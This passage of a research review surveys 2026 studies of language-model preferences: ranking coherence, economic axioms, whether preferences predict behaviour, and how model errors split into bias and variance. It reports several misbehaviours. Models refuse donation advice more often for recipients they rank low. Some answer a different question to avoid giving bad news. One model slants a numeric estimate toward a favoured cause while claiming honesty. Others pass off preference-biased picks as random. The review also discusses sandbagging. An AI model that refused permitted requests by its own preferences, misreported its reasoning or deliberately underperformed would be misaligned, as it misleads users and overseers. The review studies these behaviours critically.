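Here t is the step, γ_c measures how easily the ladder's statements beat comparison statement c, and σ converts a number into a probability. A positive β means that better steps win more often. Ajayi and colleagues then take one trial that the ladder statement won and one that it lost, and check whether the formula gave the ladder statement a higher probability of winning in the first. Guessing would succeed half the time. The formula succeeds on 91.8 per cent of held-out pairs, compared with 66.4 per cent when they shuffle the step numbers. The models do respond to the improvements, so they conclude that the problem is that the models fail to keep the steps in order.

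However, the strict score can also be too lenient, because a flat curve passes. If a model prefers the comparison statement to every step of a ladder, all seven of its win rates are zero. This is coherent if the comparison statement describes something far better, but it doesn't show that the model can keep the steps in order. Opus with reasoning passes on 80.1 per cent of curves but has a significant upward trend on only 58.0 per cent, so at least 22 per cent of its curves pass without a clear rise.

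Reasoning lowers the percentage of curves that trend upward in all six models tested both with and without it. Part of the gain in the strict score may therefore come from flatter curves, where the model stays more firmly on one side at every step. The held-out test gives some independent support for a real improvement in the GPT-5.4 family, where reasoning raises the success rate on that test by 8.9 points for Nano and by 2 to 2.5 points for the other two models.

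GLM-4.5 Base, the only base model in the experiment, has the lowest strict score, 10.1 per cent. The gap is poor evidence that post-training creates coherence, because Ajayi and colleagues read the base model's preferences from probabilities instead of counting answers. Two steps will rarely have exactly the same probability, so the base model has few of the ties that help an assistant's curves to pass.

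### Ladders that language models wrote and checked

A language model might write steps that are out of order or hard to tell apart, and another model might fail to notice. The audit only partly protects against this. Of the 146 ladders, 9 clearly passed the check that each step changed only one quality. Another 115 were inconclusive, and Ajayi and colleagues did not exclude them because they wanted strong evidence before removing a ladder. They acknowledge that the models may be unable to distinguish some neighbouring steps.

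GPT-5.4 Standard with reasoning gets 0.6 per cent of the direct comparisons wrong. Even if all those errors were between neighbouring steps, it would misjudge only about 2 per cent of neighbouring comparisons. Its curves dip on at least 6.9 per cent of moves, so a wrong order within the ladders can't explain most of the failures. But a step can be recognisably better and still matter very little against an unrelated outcome, and then a slight effect of wording could reverse the win rates.

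Scores also depend on the subject. With reasoning on, the models average 89 per cent on ladders about life and species and 39 per cent on those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in their training text. That is plausible, but each category has few ladders. There are four on life and species, three on personal freedom, and only one on religion, where scores are also low.

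### Several rankings in one model

Ladders can show that a model's choices don't fit a single ranking, but not what would describe them better. Chawla and colleagues test their idea that the choices come from a mixture of consistent rankings. They asked seven open-weight models to compare pairs of items within four sets of 50: jokes, people in the path of a runaway car, US cities by population, and isotopes by half-life. The car dilemmas come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people whom a driverless car should spare. Every pair appeared in both orders, with four wordings and random labels.

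The researchers measured how far the choices violated strong stochastic transitivity and estimated how large the violations would be if the choices came from a single ranking with random noise. The observed violations were significantly larger in nearly all cases, and they persisted when the wording and order were held fixed. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

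The test used by Chawla and colleagues assumes the same noise for every item, so choices generated by a Thurstonian model with unequal variances can fail it. They therefore go too far in presenting the result as a rejection of every model with a single utility and random noise, including the Thurstonian model of Mazeika and colleagues. A cycle in the majority choices, as in the athlete example, is stronger evidence against such models.

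Their alternative assigns each answer to one of up to five rankings:

P(i ≻ j) = Σₖ πₖ [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ) ]

The weight πₖ is the share of answers that follow ranking k, and θᵢₖ is the score of item i in that ranking. With probability αₖ, the model picks one of the two options at random. To count the rankings that matter, Chawla and colleagues use the weights to compute an effective number of rankings. This number is 1 if a single ranking has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally.

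On the Moral Machine dilemmas, the effective number of rankings is one for Google's Gemma 4 31B, 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B and 2.57 for humans. The DeepSeek figure is doubtful because it is close to the maximum of five, and the method recovers rankings less reliably when the true number is five. The human ranking with the most weight, at 59 per cent, favours children and pregnant women and resembles Gemma 4's ranking. Another, with 26 per cent, favours doctors and executives.

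A model can produce several rankings without having several sets of values, as the factual questions show. DeepSeek-R1 ranks Denver third by population in two of its components and 41st in the dominant one. Its knowledge of the city's size is unstable, which Chawla and colleagues call "structured confusion". They also suggest that models with no useful knowledge of half-lives can settle on one uninformative ranking, so a single ranking isn't always a good sign either.

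To check that the extra rankings were not just fitting noise, they held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the choices. The mixture matched or beat a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and half-lives. However, the single-ranking versions used here also lack a separate variance for each item, so the result does not show whether the mixture would beat the full Thurstonian model.

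Hidden rankings also complicate comparisons between models. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS rank the Moral Machine characters differently overall, yet some of their hidden rankings agree. Other pairs of models have similar overall rankings but disagree in some of their hidden ones. Similarity in average utilities is therefore an incomplete measure of value convergence.

### Economic axioms and the irrelevant third option

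*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* replaces arbitrary outcomes with investment portfolios. Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster describe each portfolio by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk, and ask twelve models to pick one without reasoning first. Because both quantities are numbers, Buchanan and Foster can construct pairs in which one portfolio has a higher expected return and a lower standard deviation. Every model favours that portfolio every time. These pairs resemble the direct comparisons within a ladder, on which models also do well.

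Transitivity is nearly perfect too. The scores range from 0.957 to 1.000 for eleven of the models, with Claude 4.5 Haiku lower at 0.857. Within this narrow domain, one simple utility function also does well:

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

Here μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures risk aversion. After correcting for position bias, Buchanan and Foster find that this function explains 89 to 98 per cent of the variation in how strongly the open-weight models favour one portfolio over another. All twelve models are risk-averse, to different degrees.

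The models do much worse on independence of irrelevant alternatives. Buchanan and Foster offer portfolios A and B, then add a portfolio C that is worse than both and check whether the odds of choosing A over B stay the same. The score is 2/(1 + r), where r is the factor by which the odds change in either direction. The score is 1 if the odds don't change and 0.5 if they triple. Average scores range from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B.

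A model can get a low score without changing its choice. Suppose it favours A over B 99 per cent of the time, and 99.9 per cent when C appears. The odds have grown about tenfold, so the score is only 0.18, but the model picks A almost every time in both cases. Models with strong preferences are more prone to this. Gemma 4 responds most sharply to differences between portfolios and has the lowest score, while Llama 3.1 8B responds least and has the highest. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their intensity isn't, which affects choices mainly when the model is close to indifferent.

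When the two portfolios are identical, most of the models put nearly all the probability on one letter. This position bias costs the investor nothing, since either choice gives the same portfolio, but it confirms that a model's confidence in an answer can come from the format.

### Moral answers under one ethical approach

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, test whether a model giving moral advice in its own words contradicts itself when the prompts imply the same ethical theory without naming it. The theories are deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules; utilitarianism, which judges them by their results; and virtue ethics, which considers the character of the person acting.

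Nokhiz and colleagues wrote four scenarios, each with three prompts per theory, and put all 36 to GPT-OSS 20B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. In one scenario, a woman with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child tells her that he is at the shop. Gemini-based programs and human annotators translated the answers into logical statements about what is permitted or required. The researchers looked for contradictions between answers to the same scenario under the same theory.

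They highlight a contradiction rate of up to 78 per cent, which comes from the dementia scenario under deontology, where 7 of 9 pairs of answers conflict. Over the whole experiment, 19 of 108 pairs (18 per cent) conflict, and 24 of the 36 combinations of model, scenario and theory have no conflicts. Llama has 10 conflicts, GPT-OSS has 5, and Mistral, the smallest model, has 4.

Some of these conflicts may come from the method. One dementia prompt presents the lie as breaking a duty to tell the truth, and another presents telling the truth as breaking a duty to protect the mother. Both end with the question of whether "this" is morally correct, so the model judges a different act against a different duty each time. In a worked example, one answer bases the decision on motives and consequences, while the other says to weigh honesty against harm. Nokhiz and colleagues count this as an inconsistency,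 though a person could hold both views. The experiment is better evidence that these models follow a prompt's emphasis than that they hold contradictory principles.

### Dollar judgements on someone else's behalf

A related test concerns preferences that a model infers for another person, so it bears only indirectly on the model's own. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of what somebody wants in a flight, flat or hotel room. They asked the models for the most this person would pay for each item, and how much the price of one of two offers would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

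The two kinds of answer should agree. If someone would pay up to $300 for a room that costs $250, and up to $340 for one that costs $270, the second is the better deal by $20, so its price could rise by $20 before the person stopped preferring it. Ford and colleagues assign each item the dollar value that best fits all the answers, then test whether the remaining errors are larger than chance would explain.

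The test rejects a single utility function in all nine groups of questions for five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and in four groups for Qwen 3.6 27B. Qwen has the largest errors on hotels, so its answers probably vary too much for the test to detect every inconsistency. Typical errors are 1.6 to 6.1 per cent of the price for flights and flats, and 19 to 45 per cent for hotels.

This is stricter than requiring a consistent ranking, because the amounts have to agree as well as the order. Answers to the two kinds of question clearly favour opposite offers in only 2 to 12.5 per cent of comparisons. What people say they would pay also shifts with the wording, and Ford and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison, so their results don't show that models are less consistent than the people they stand in for.

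### Which properties rise with scale

The portfolio experiment includes three pairs of larger and smaller models from the same family, so their transitivity and independence can be compared directly. In this table, 1 is a perfect score.

| Family | Transitivity, smaller | Transitivity, larger | Independence, smaller | Independence, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.920 | 0.763 |
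| Qwen 3 (8B and 14B) | 0.957 | 0.983 | 0.644 | 0.322 |
| GPT-4o (mini and full) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.301 |

Transitivity rises slightly or is already perfect, which agrees with the falling cycle rates in *Utility Engineering*. Independence scores fall in all three families, although they also fall when a model's preferences become stronger. Larger models thus seem to choose more decisively and with fewer cycles, but the strength of their preferences still depends on the other options available.

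The score for order along a ladder doesn't rise steadily with model size. In the GPT-5.4 family, it peaks at Mini. Newer and larger models also don't always need fewer rankings. On the Moral Machine dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B needs about two and Gemma 4 31B needs one, but on jokes Gemma 3 12B needs one and Gemma 4 31B needs about three.

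## Whether stated preferences show in what models do

Most of the choices described so far had no effect on anything the model did next. A model that consistently ranks one outcome above another might still work equally hard for both, so several studies from 2026 test whether measured preferences predict behaviour. The studies examine which tasks models choose, how they decide on diagnoses, what advice they give and how well they write.

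### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang and colleagues tested 20 models from ten providers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their study, in which models have to do the task they choose, has three designs:

- The model chooses between a short version of a task and one with twice as many items. Three of the tasks are tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words and writing Roman numerals) and three are creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms).
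- The model chooses which of two questions to answer. The 200 questions include 180 from Quora, a website where people post questions for others to answer, with 20 from each of nine types, such as troubleshooting and relationship advice.
- The model chooses between two pieces of professional work from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark. The 180 tasks are spread evenly over nine sectors of the economy.

Wang and colleagues call the other 20 questions "leisure" questions. They asked models to write essays on any topic, then had a language model invent questions that would draw out similar essays. For example, an essay on fungi led to a casual question about what makes fungi so special.

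To turn the choices into scores, Wang and colleagues use a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a single number and has no separate variances like those of a Thurstonian model. If option i appears first, the probability of choosing it over j is

P(i ≻ j) = σ( βᵢ − βⱼ + α )

where β is an option's score, α is the pull of the first position and σ converts a number into a probability. They report the scores on the Elo scale used for chess ratings. A lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about 76 per cent of the time, and a lead of 600 points to about 97 per cent.

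The study didn't compare these choices with ones where models chose between the same tasks without having to do them, so it can't show whether having to do the task changed any answers. In the GDPval design, the researchers cut the work off after about 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) to save money, but the models didn't know this when they chose.

### Tedious and creative work

A model could prefer short tasks simply because they require less text. To separate this from an aversion to tedium, Wang and colleagues compare tedious and creative tasks that take the same number of tokens. For each kind, they estimate how often the model picks the short version across a range of lengths. They measure tedium aversion as the gap between the two rates.

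The gap tends to be larger in more capable models. Its correlation with capability is 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that don't, though the second figure is not statistically significant. Among the reasoning models, the more capable ones are more likely to choose short tedious tasks and long creative ones.

Wang and colleagues point out that an aversion to tedious work is of no use to developers, whose customers often want to automate that work. They take this as a sign that developers did not deliberately train the preference into the model. But unlike the creative tasks, the tedious ones have answers that someone could check, so a model that had learned to avoid mistakes might also choose fewer conversion tasks and more metaphor tasks.

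### Preferred questions and jobs

Nearly every model prefers the leisure questions, often by hundreds of points. Concept explanations and troubleshooting come next, while requests for product recommendations and ethical judgements score well below average for all 20 models. The topics models write about when left alone therefore help predict which questions they choose. However, the leisure questions are the only ones in this set that a language model wrote. The researchers told it to imitate the casual style of real posts, but traces of its own style may have made these questions more attractive.

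In a second analysis, the models labelled 514 questions on 15 features, and Wang and colleagues estimated each feature's effect with the others held constant. Explicit obscenity lowers a question's score by 463 points, and a high chance that the honest answer would be unwelcome lowers it by 310. Wang and colleagues call the second effect "covert sycophancy", because the model avoids giving bad news by answering something else. This label goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The models always had another question available, so the result doesn't show that they would evade an uncomfortable question if a user asked only that one.

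Models favour jobs in professional, scientific and technical services and avoid those in real estate. Wang and colleagues expected models to like programming, since developers train them heavily on it, but the researchers see no obvious source in training for the aversion to real estate.

### Preference cycles and position bias

More capable models have fewer preference cycles on the questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate. Preference strength, the average distance of the fitted win probabilities from 50 per cent, rises with capability, with a correlation of 0.51 on the questions and 0.55 on the jobs. Wang and colleagues find the same trends as *Utility Engineering* in newer models and with choices that the models act on.

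The result for cycles on the questions also holds for six other measures of capability, with correlations from −0.64 to −0.82. One of these is the model's release date (−0.69), so newer training methods could explain part of the trend, as with *Utility Engineering*.

Position bias complicates the result further. The strength measure removes it, but the cycle rate uses the models' actual choices, which still include it. When choosing between jobs, Llama 3.3 70B favours the first option by odds of 257 to 1. Because the options appear in random order, a model with this bias chooses almost at random, which produces many cycles.

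When Wang and colleagues exclude models with a position bias of 200 points or more, the correlation on the questions weakens to −0.60 across 14 models. The rank correlation weakens to −0.43 and is no longer significant. On the jobs, the correlation is −0.25 across 13 models, which is also not significant. The researchers acknowledge that weak, biased models may have inflated the job result.

They nevertheless consider the full sample more representative, because they count choices that form cycles as incoherent whether the cause is position bias or an inconsistent utility function. This is reasonable if the aim is to predict behaviour, since someone who offers a model two tasks will get the biased choice. The full sample is less convincing as evidence that preferences themselves become more orderly, because a model could reduce its cycle rate just by making better use of the second description,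 without changing which tasks it favours.

Excluding the biased models is also an imperfect test, because four of the seven models removed from the job data are among the six least capable in the study. Removing them narrows the range of capability, which would usually weaken a correlation even if the trend were real. The evidence that cycle rates fall as capability grows is therefore fairly good for the questions and inconclusive for the jobs.

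### How far the models agree

Wang and colleagues also compare the rankings of every pair of models. A rank correlation of 1 means two models put the options in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated.

| What the models rank | Median rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Types of question | 0.79 |
| Individual questions | 0.63 |
| Sectors of the economy | 0.53 |
| Individual jobs | 0.46 |

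The models' shared preference for leisure questions explains only part of their agreement on question types. If two models both put leisure first and ordered the other nine types at random, their correlation would average about 0.27. The models must therefore also agree on many of the other types. They agree less on jobs, and several pairs of models have sector rankings that are uncorrelated or slightly negatively correlated.

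Weaker models tend to agree more with other weaker models about the jobs, and stronger models with other stronger ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two groups had different kinds of training, or that some preferences appear only as capability grows. High average agreement in one sample doesn't establish value convergence, because it could come from two groups that each agree internally, even if similarity doesn't rise with capability.

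The models look especially alike in their free writing. Each model wrote 20 essays on subjects of its choice, and Llama 3.3 70B labelled 336 of the 400 "contemplative". The most common theme was memory, with 38 essays. In a second setting, the models had "free time" with a command line and web access. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often made mathematical pictures, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. Some weaker models got confused by the tools and stopped early.

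Part of this contrast comes from the researchers' choice of labels. "Contemplative" is a broad label, and the most common theme accounts for less than a tenth of the essays, whereas astronomy news is a much narrower category. Still, the models that write in a similar tone do noticeably different things with tools, so comparing only their writing could overstate how similar they are.

### Medical decisions and the priorities models report

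Another way to test a stated preference is to ask a model for its priorities and check whether its decisions fit them. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did this with simplified medical cases on heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. The model estimated the probability that a patient had a condition and, in response to a separate prompt, diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred the decision.

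The researchers assume that each choice has an expected cost:

- diagnosing the condition costs (1 − p) × c_FP, where c_FP is the cost of a false alarm;
- ruling it out costs p × c_FN, where c_FN is the cost of missing the condition;
- deferring costs c_defer.

Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed condition and 0.5 for a deferral. At a probability of 20 per cent, diagnosing and ruling out both have an expected penalty of 0.8, so the model should defer. At 70 per cent, diagnosing has an expected penalty of only 0.3 and is the best choice. Yamin and colleagues infer the penalties that best explain the model's decisions, given its probability estimates. They also ask the model directly how it weighs the errors.

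This table shows the percentage of decisions that match each set of costs.

| Model | Costs the model reports in general | Costs it reports for the case | Costs fitted to its decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2 | 28.0 | 82.2 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0 | 57.9 | 74.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2 | 32.4 | 73.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8 | 60.4 | 61.3 |

The fitted costs describe the decisions better than the self-reports do in every case, though for Llama the advantage is small. Some advantage is expected, because the researchers fit the costs to the same decisions they test them on. Some models also defer almost every time, which makes their decisions easy to match. But the self-reports are clearly poor guides to the decisions of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and DeepSeek-R1. All four models say they weigh a missed condition more heavily, relative to a false alarm,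 than their decisions show. Wang and colleagues cite a similar gap in moral scenarios, where models often depart from the values they report.

Yamin and colleagues call the fitted costs revealed preferences because they infer them from the models' decisions, but the term applies only loosely, since no patient's treatment depends on the answers. The fitted costs also depend on the prompt. When the researchers add a probability to the case description, the models defer less, as if deferring had a higher cost. When the researchers tell a model which costs to use, its decisions usually shift in the right direction, but often by too little or too much, and sometimes they shift the wrong way.

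### Donation advice, refusals and accuracy

Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked whether preferences influence a model's work when nobody tells it to act on them. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), they tested five unnamed leading models from two providers. They first had each model choose between all pairs of 72 possible donation recipients, and also rank 36 of them directly. The rankings from the two methods agree closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

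The models then advised simulated users on which of two entities to support. Their advice closely matched their own rankings, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When users asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. These correlations are strong, but asking a model which of two charities someone should support is very close to asking which it prefers. The models were also told that the user understood the decision was subjective, which may have made them more likely to give their own view.

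Models' refusals also varied with their stated preferences. Models often decline to recommend a donation, so Slama and colleagues repeated each request until they got an answer, up to 100 times. All five models took more attempts to answer for entities they ranked lower, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Three of the models also explained their refusals differently, calling the donation a personal decision in 96 to 99 per cent of refusals for the entities they ranked highest, but in only 51 to 61 per cent for those they ranked lowest. A user would have no way of knowing that a model was more likely to refuse for one charity than for another.

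Slama and colleagues tested whether models work better for the entities they prefer. They used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and told each model that correct answers would help a user win money for a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money would go to an entity they preferred. One showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no significant relation.

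In the clearest case, preference and accuracy have a correlation of 0.64, but accuracy rises only from 88.9 per cent for the least preferred entities to 89.5 per cent for the most preferred. That is about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. The correlation is high because accuracy follows the order of preference fairly regularly, but it is a poor measure of the effect's size.

Slama and colleagues found no significant effect for any model on harder tasks that require web searches or computer security skills. This is weak evidence of no effect, because they used only ten entities per model, 53 web search tasks and 16 security tasks. They acknowledge that they could have missed a small difference.

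Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may override their preferences during a task, or that the preferences may be shallow associations with little influence on behaviour. Under the first explanation, the preferences could reappear where helpfulness training has less force. The experiment was partly motivated by concern about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, but the researchers say in the abstract on the institute's website that they did not measure sandbagging directly.

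### Preferred outcomes as a reward for good writing

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, by Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman, tests motivation more directly. They fitted separate utility functions for seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The functions covered political policies and numbers of lives saved among different religions, nationalities and animal species. On average, they correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices.

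The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese passages into English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each model did the same task twice, once for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other language models judged which of the two pieces was better, without seeing the outcomes at stake.

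When ties are excluded, the work done for the preferred outcome wins 51.2 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6). None of the 28 combinations of model and task shows a reliable advantage. Letting the models reason before writing essays makes no difference.

A result close to 50 per cent could simply mean that the judges can't tell good work from bad, or that the models have no control over their quality. To rule this out, Zhou and Ackerman ran three further comparisons with the same tasks and judges:

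| Comparison | Wins for the first version (%) |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or dispreferred outcome | 51.2 |
| Told to try hard or given the normal prompt | 76.8 |
| Called "world-class" or called "skilled" | 61.2 |
| Success funds a harmful cause or no named cause | 40.5 |

Telling the models to try hard produces a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models can produce better work and the judges can detect it. Work done for a preferred outcome is no better than work done with the normal prompt, and the instruction to try hard easily beats both. The models therefore could have done better work for a preferred outcome, so they were not already doing their best for any reward.

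The effect also doesn't grow reliably when the difference in utility is larger. Models write no better when the reward is saving 1,000 people than when a competition has no stated reward. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, they solve 57.7 per cent when the reward is an outcome they prefer, 59.5 per cent when it is one they disprefer and 57.3 per cent when there is no reward.

This is good evidence against a large effect on these tasks, but the confidence interval includes a small advantage for preferred outcomes. The judges rated more than half of the 8,400 comparisons as ties. The models may not have believed that an essay would lead a sponsor to save lives. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most advanced models, and a short piece of writing may reveal little about how a model behaves over a long project.

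The drop in quality for harmful causes is harder to reconcile with Zhou and Ackerman's conclusion that elicited preferences don't act as incentives. In three of the four sets of outcomes, even a low-ranked outcome usually saves a life, so most comparisons are between a good outcome and a better one. A model's work might not improve for the better outcome and still get worse for a cause the model opposes. Developers had probably trained models to oppose the harmful causes, so the drop may also be a milder form of refusal. The policy outcomes offer a partial check, because many models rank policies such as a total abortion ban very low. For these policies too, a larger difference in utility doesn't reliably produce better work.

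*Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about Ackerman and Zhou's experiment, also describes the rankings as generally similar across models, including some unintended preferences between nationalities. Ackerman and Zhou ran the incentive test partly because such biases would be harmful if they affected real behaviour.

### Preferences that influence other answers

Models can also favour an outcome by changing the content of an answer, without putting in more effort. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet with a friend that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models shifted their estimates towards the side that benefited the good cause. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6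 started at 54 million spots and repeatedly lowered its estimate to 36 million, below the 40 million threshold, while insisting that it was being honest.

In that test, the researchers infer the value from the same answers it is supposed to explain. Another of their tests measures the preference separately. They first ask models which leisure activities they prefer, then ask them in a new conversation to pick one of two activities at random for a user. GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models more often pick the activities they prefer. The bias persists even when the models have a tool for choosing randomly, and they usually present the choice as random.

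Betley and colleagues also report an exploratory experiment in which models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favour the recipient. This conflicts with the lack of an effect on writing. The results may differ because the transfer itself benefits the recipient, whereas an essay helps only through a promised donation, but neither study tests this. Betley and colleagues caution that many of their effects are small and that they tested no high-stakes real-world tasks.

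Stated preferences seem to predict behaviour better when the question closely matches the behaviour. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) criticises earlier studies for trying to predict specific behaviour from broad personality traits, which are weak predictors even in people. But a close match isn't always enough. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits preferences to models' answers and uses them to predict moves in the last round of a game, when there is nothing left to plan for. The predictions are most consistently wrong about how much money the model earns for itself.

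On present evidence, measured preferences predict well what donation advice a model gives and which donation requests it refuses. They also predict some supposedly neutral choices. They predict accuracy and writing quality poorly, at least when the reward is a promised donation. If models from different developers share a ranking, the most likely effect is that their users receive advice slanted in the same direction.

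## Separating systematic from random mistakes

A model can favour an outcome and still fail to bring it about because it makes mistakes. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) study what those mistakes look like as models become more capable. A model might fail by consistently pursuing the wrong aim, or by acting so erratically that it pursues no aim. The research came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

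### Bias and variance over repeated runs

Hägele and colleagues give a model the same task many times, compare the results with the right answer, and split the average error in two:

Error = Bias² + Variance

The bias is the distance between the average result and the right one. The variance measures how widely the individual results scatter around their own average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

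Error-incoherence = Variance / (Bias² + Variance)

It is zero if the model makes the same mistake every time, and close to 100 per cent if nearly all the error is random.

Error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, can rise while a model improves. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.04, and a larger one has 0.01 and 0.02. The total error falls from 0.08 to 0.03, but error-incoherence rises from 50 to 67 per cent because the squared bias falls by three quarters while the variance only halves.

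If a model passes a pass-or-fail test in a share p of its runs, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). These add up to 1 − p, so its error-incoherence is p. If the model's pass rate rises from 50 to 90 per cent, its error-incoherence on that test therefore rises from 50 to 90 per cent too. Across many tests, the measure is roughly the chance that, after a failure, another run would pass the same test.

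For multiple-choice questions, the calculation uses the probability a model gives each option. The main version measures distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities. Hägele and colleagues find similar patterns with squared distances.

### The tasks and the models

The main models are Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, which comes in several sizes. All of them date from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Hägele and colleagues gave them four kinds of task:

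- GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with several options
- 5,700 questions from MMLU
- SWE-bench Verified, 500 software problems where automated tests check the model's repair
- questions about a model's attitudes, such as whether it would resist being switched off, scored against the answer that safety researchers want

They collected at least 30 results per question or problem. For GPQA and MMLU, these were three answers to each of ten prompts with different worked examples, so the variance includes sensitivity to the examples as well as chance.

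### Longer reasoning and more varied failures

Error-incoherence rises on every task with the amount of reasoning a model writes or the number of actions it takes, which Hägele and colleagues call their most robust finding. On GPQA, both consistent and random errors increase on questions that need more reasoning, but the random ones increase faster. This counts against the argument of a commenter on the forum LessWrong, who thought the finding trivial because harder tasks cause more random mistakes and there is no reason for consistent ones to increase.

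Since models reason for longer on harder questions, the cause could be difficulty rather than length. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each GPQA question by whether their reasoning was longer or shorter than the median. Accuracy is about the same in both halves, but error-incoherence is much higher in the longer half. Splitting SWE-bench attempts by number of actions gives a similar result.

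*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a LessWrong post, points out that this comparison doesn't settle the cause. A short argument may make only one or two options look plausible, while a long one could justify any of them. The spread of answers would then come from the question, not the model. This is a good objection to the multiple-choice result, but it fits SWE-bench less well, because each test there either passes or fails. On SWE-bench, mistakes could instead lead to longer runs, since a model that has gone wrong may take extra actions trying to recover.

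*Capable but Unreliable* (2026), a study of models on long tasks, gives more direct evidence that errors build up. The same model succeeds on some runs and fails on others. A step off the usual path to a solution makes the next step 22.7 percentage points more likely to also be off it.

A larger reasoning budget slightly lowers error-incoherence on GPQA for every model except Sonnet 4, even though unusually long reasoning goes with more erratic errors. Similarly, the GPT-5.4 models make more consistent forced choices when reasoning is on.

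Averaging several answers reduces random mistakes much more. Hägele and colleagues drew 320 answers per GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance falls in inverse proportion to the size of the group, and the bias stays the same. For the small model in the earlier example, averaging four answers would cut the variance from 0.04 to 0.01 and error-incoherence from 50 to 20 per cent. This works for exam questions, but a model that deletes a file or sends an email can't average over several attempts.

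### Larger models

The effect of size depends on the experiment.

| Experiment | Error-incoherence as size or intelligence grows |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 on easier MMLU questions | Falls |
| Qwen3 on the hardest MMLU questions | Rises |
| Gemma 3 on the hardest MMLU questions | Rises |
| Llama 3 on the hardest MMLU questions | Does not rise |
| Qwen3 on the hardest GPQA questions | Rises |
| Small models trained to imitate an optimiser | Rises |
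| Survey of opinions about coherence | Rises |

Larger Qwen3 models have less bias and less variance on all groups of MMLU questions. On the easier questions, variance falls faster than bias, so the remaining mistakes are more consistent. Some of these mistakes may come from errors in the exam's answer key, since a strong model will be marked wrong on such questions every time. The hardest questions are those on which a reference model, Qwen3 32B, reasons for longest. On these, variance falls more slowly than bias, so error-incoherence rises even though the larger models are more accurate.

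The imitation experiment uses tiny models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters. Hägele and colleagues used a simple program to generate 20,000 paths towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables, and trained the models to predict each next step. Each model then had to find its own way down from 4,096 starting points, taking 2,048 steps from each. Larger models end up closer to the lowest point, and their bias shrinks much faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that the models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably. But each model always takes its most probable step, so the variance comes from different starting points, not from repeated runs of one problem.

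The survey dates from 2023, when Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, later the paper's senior author, had four people list 60 machine learning models, organisms, well-known humans and institutions. Five others ranked the list by intelligence and six more ranked it by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The instructions described coherence partly as how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour, which is close to preference coherence. However, the rankings reflect the opinions of only eleven people. A LessWrong commenter also noted that the survey ranks a thermostat as more coherent than Google, which may only mean that a thermostat has simpler goals.

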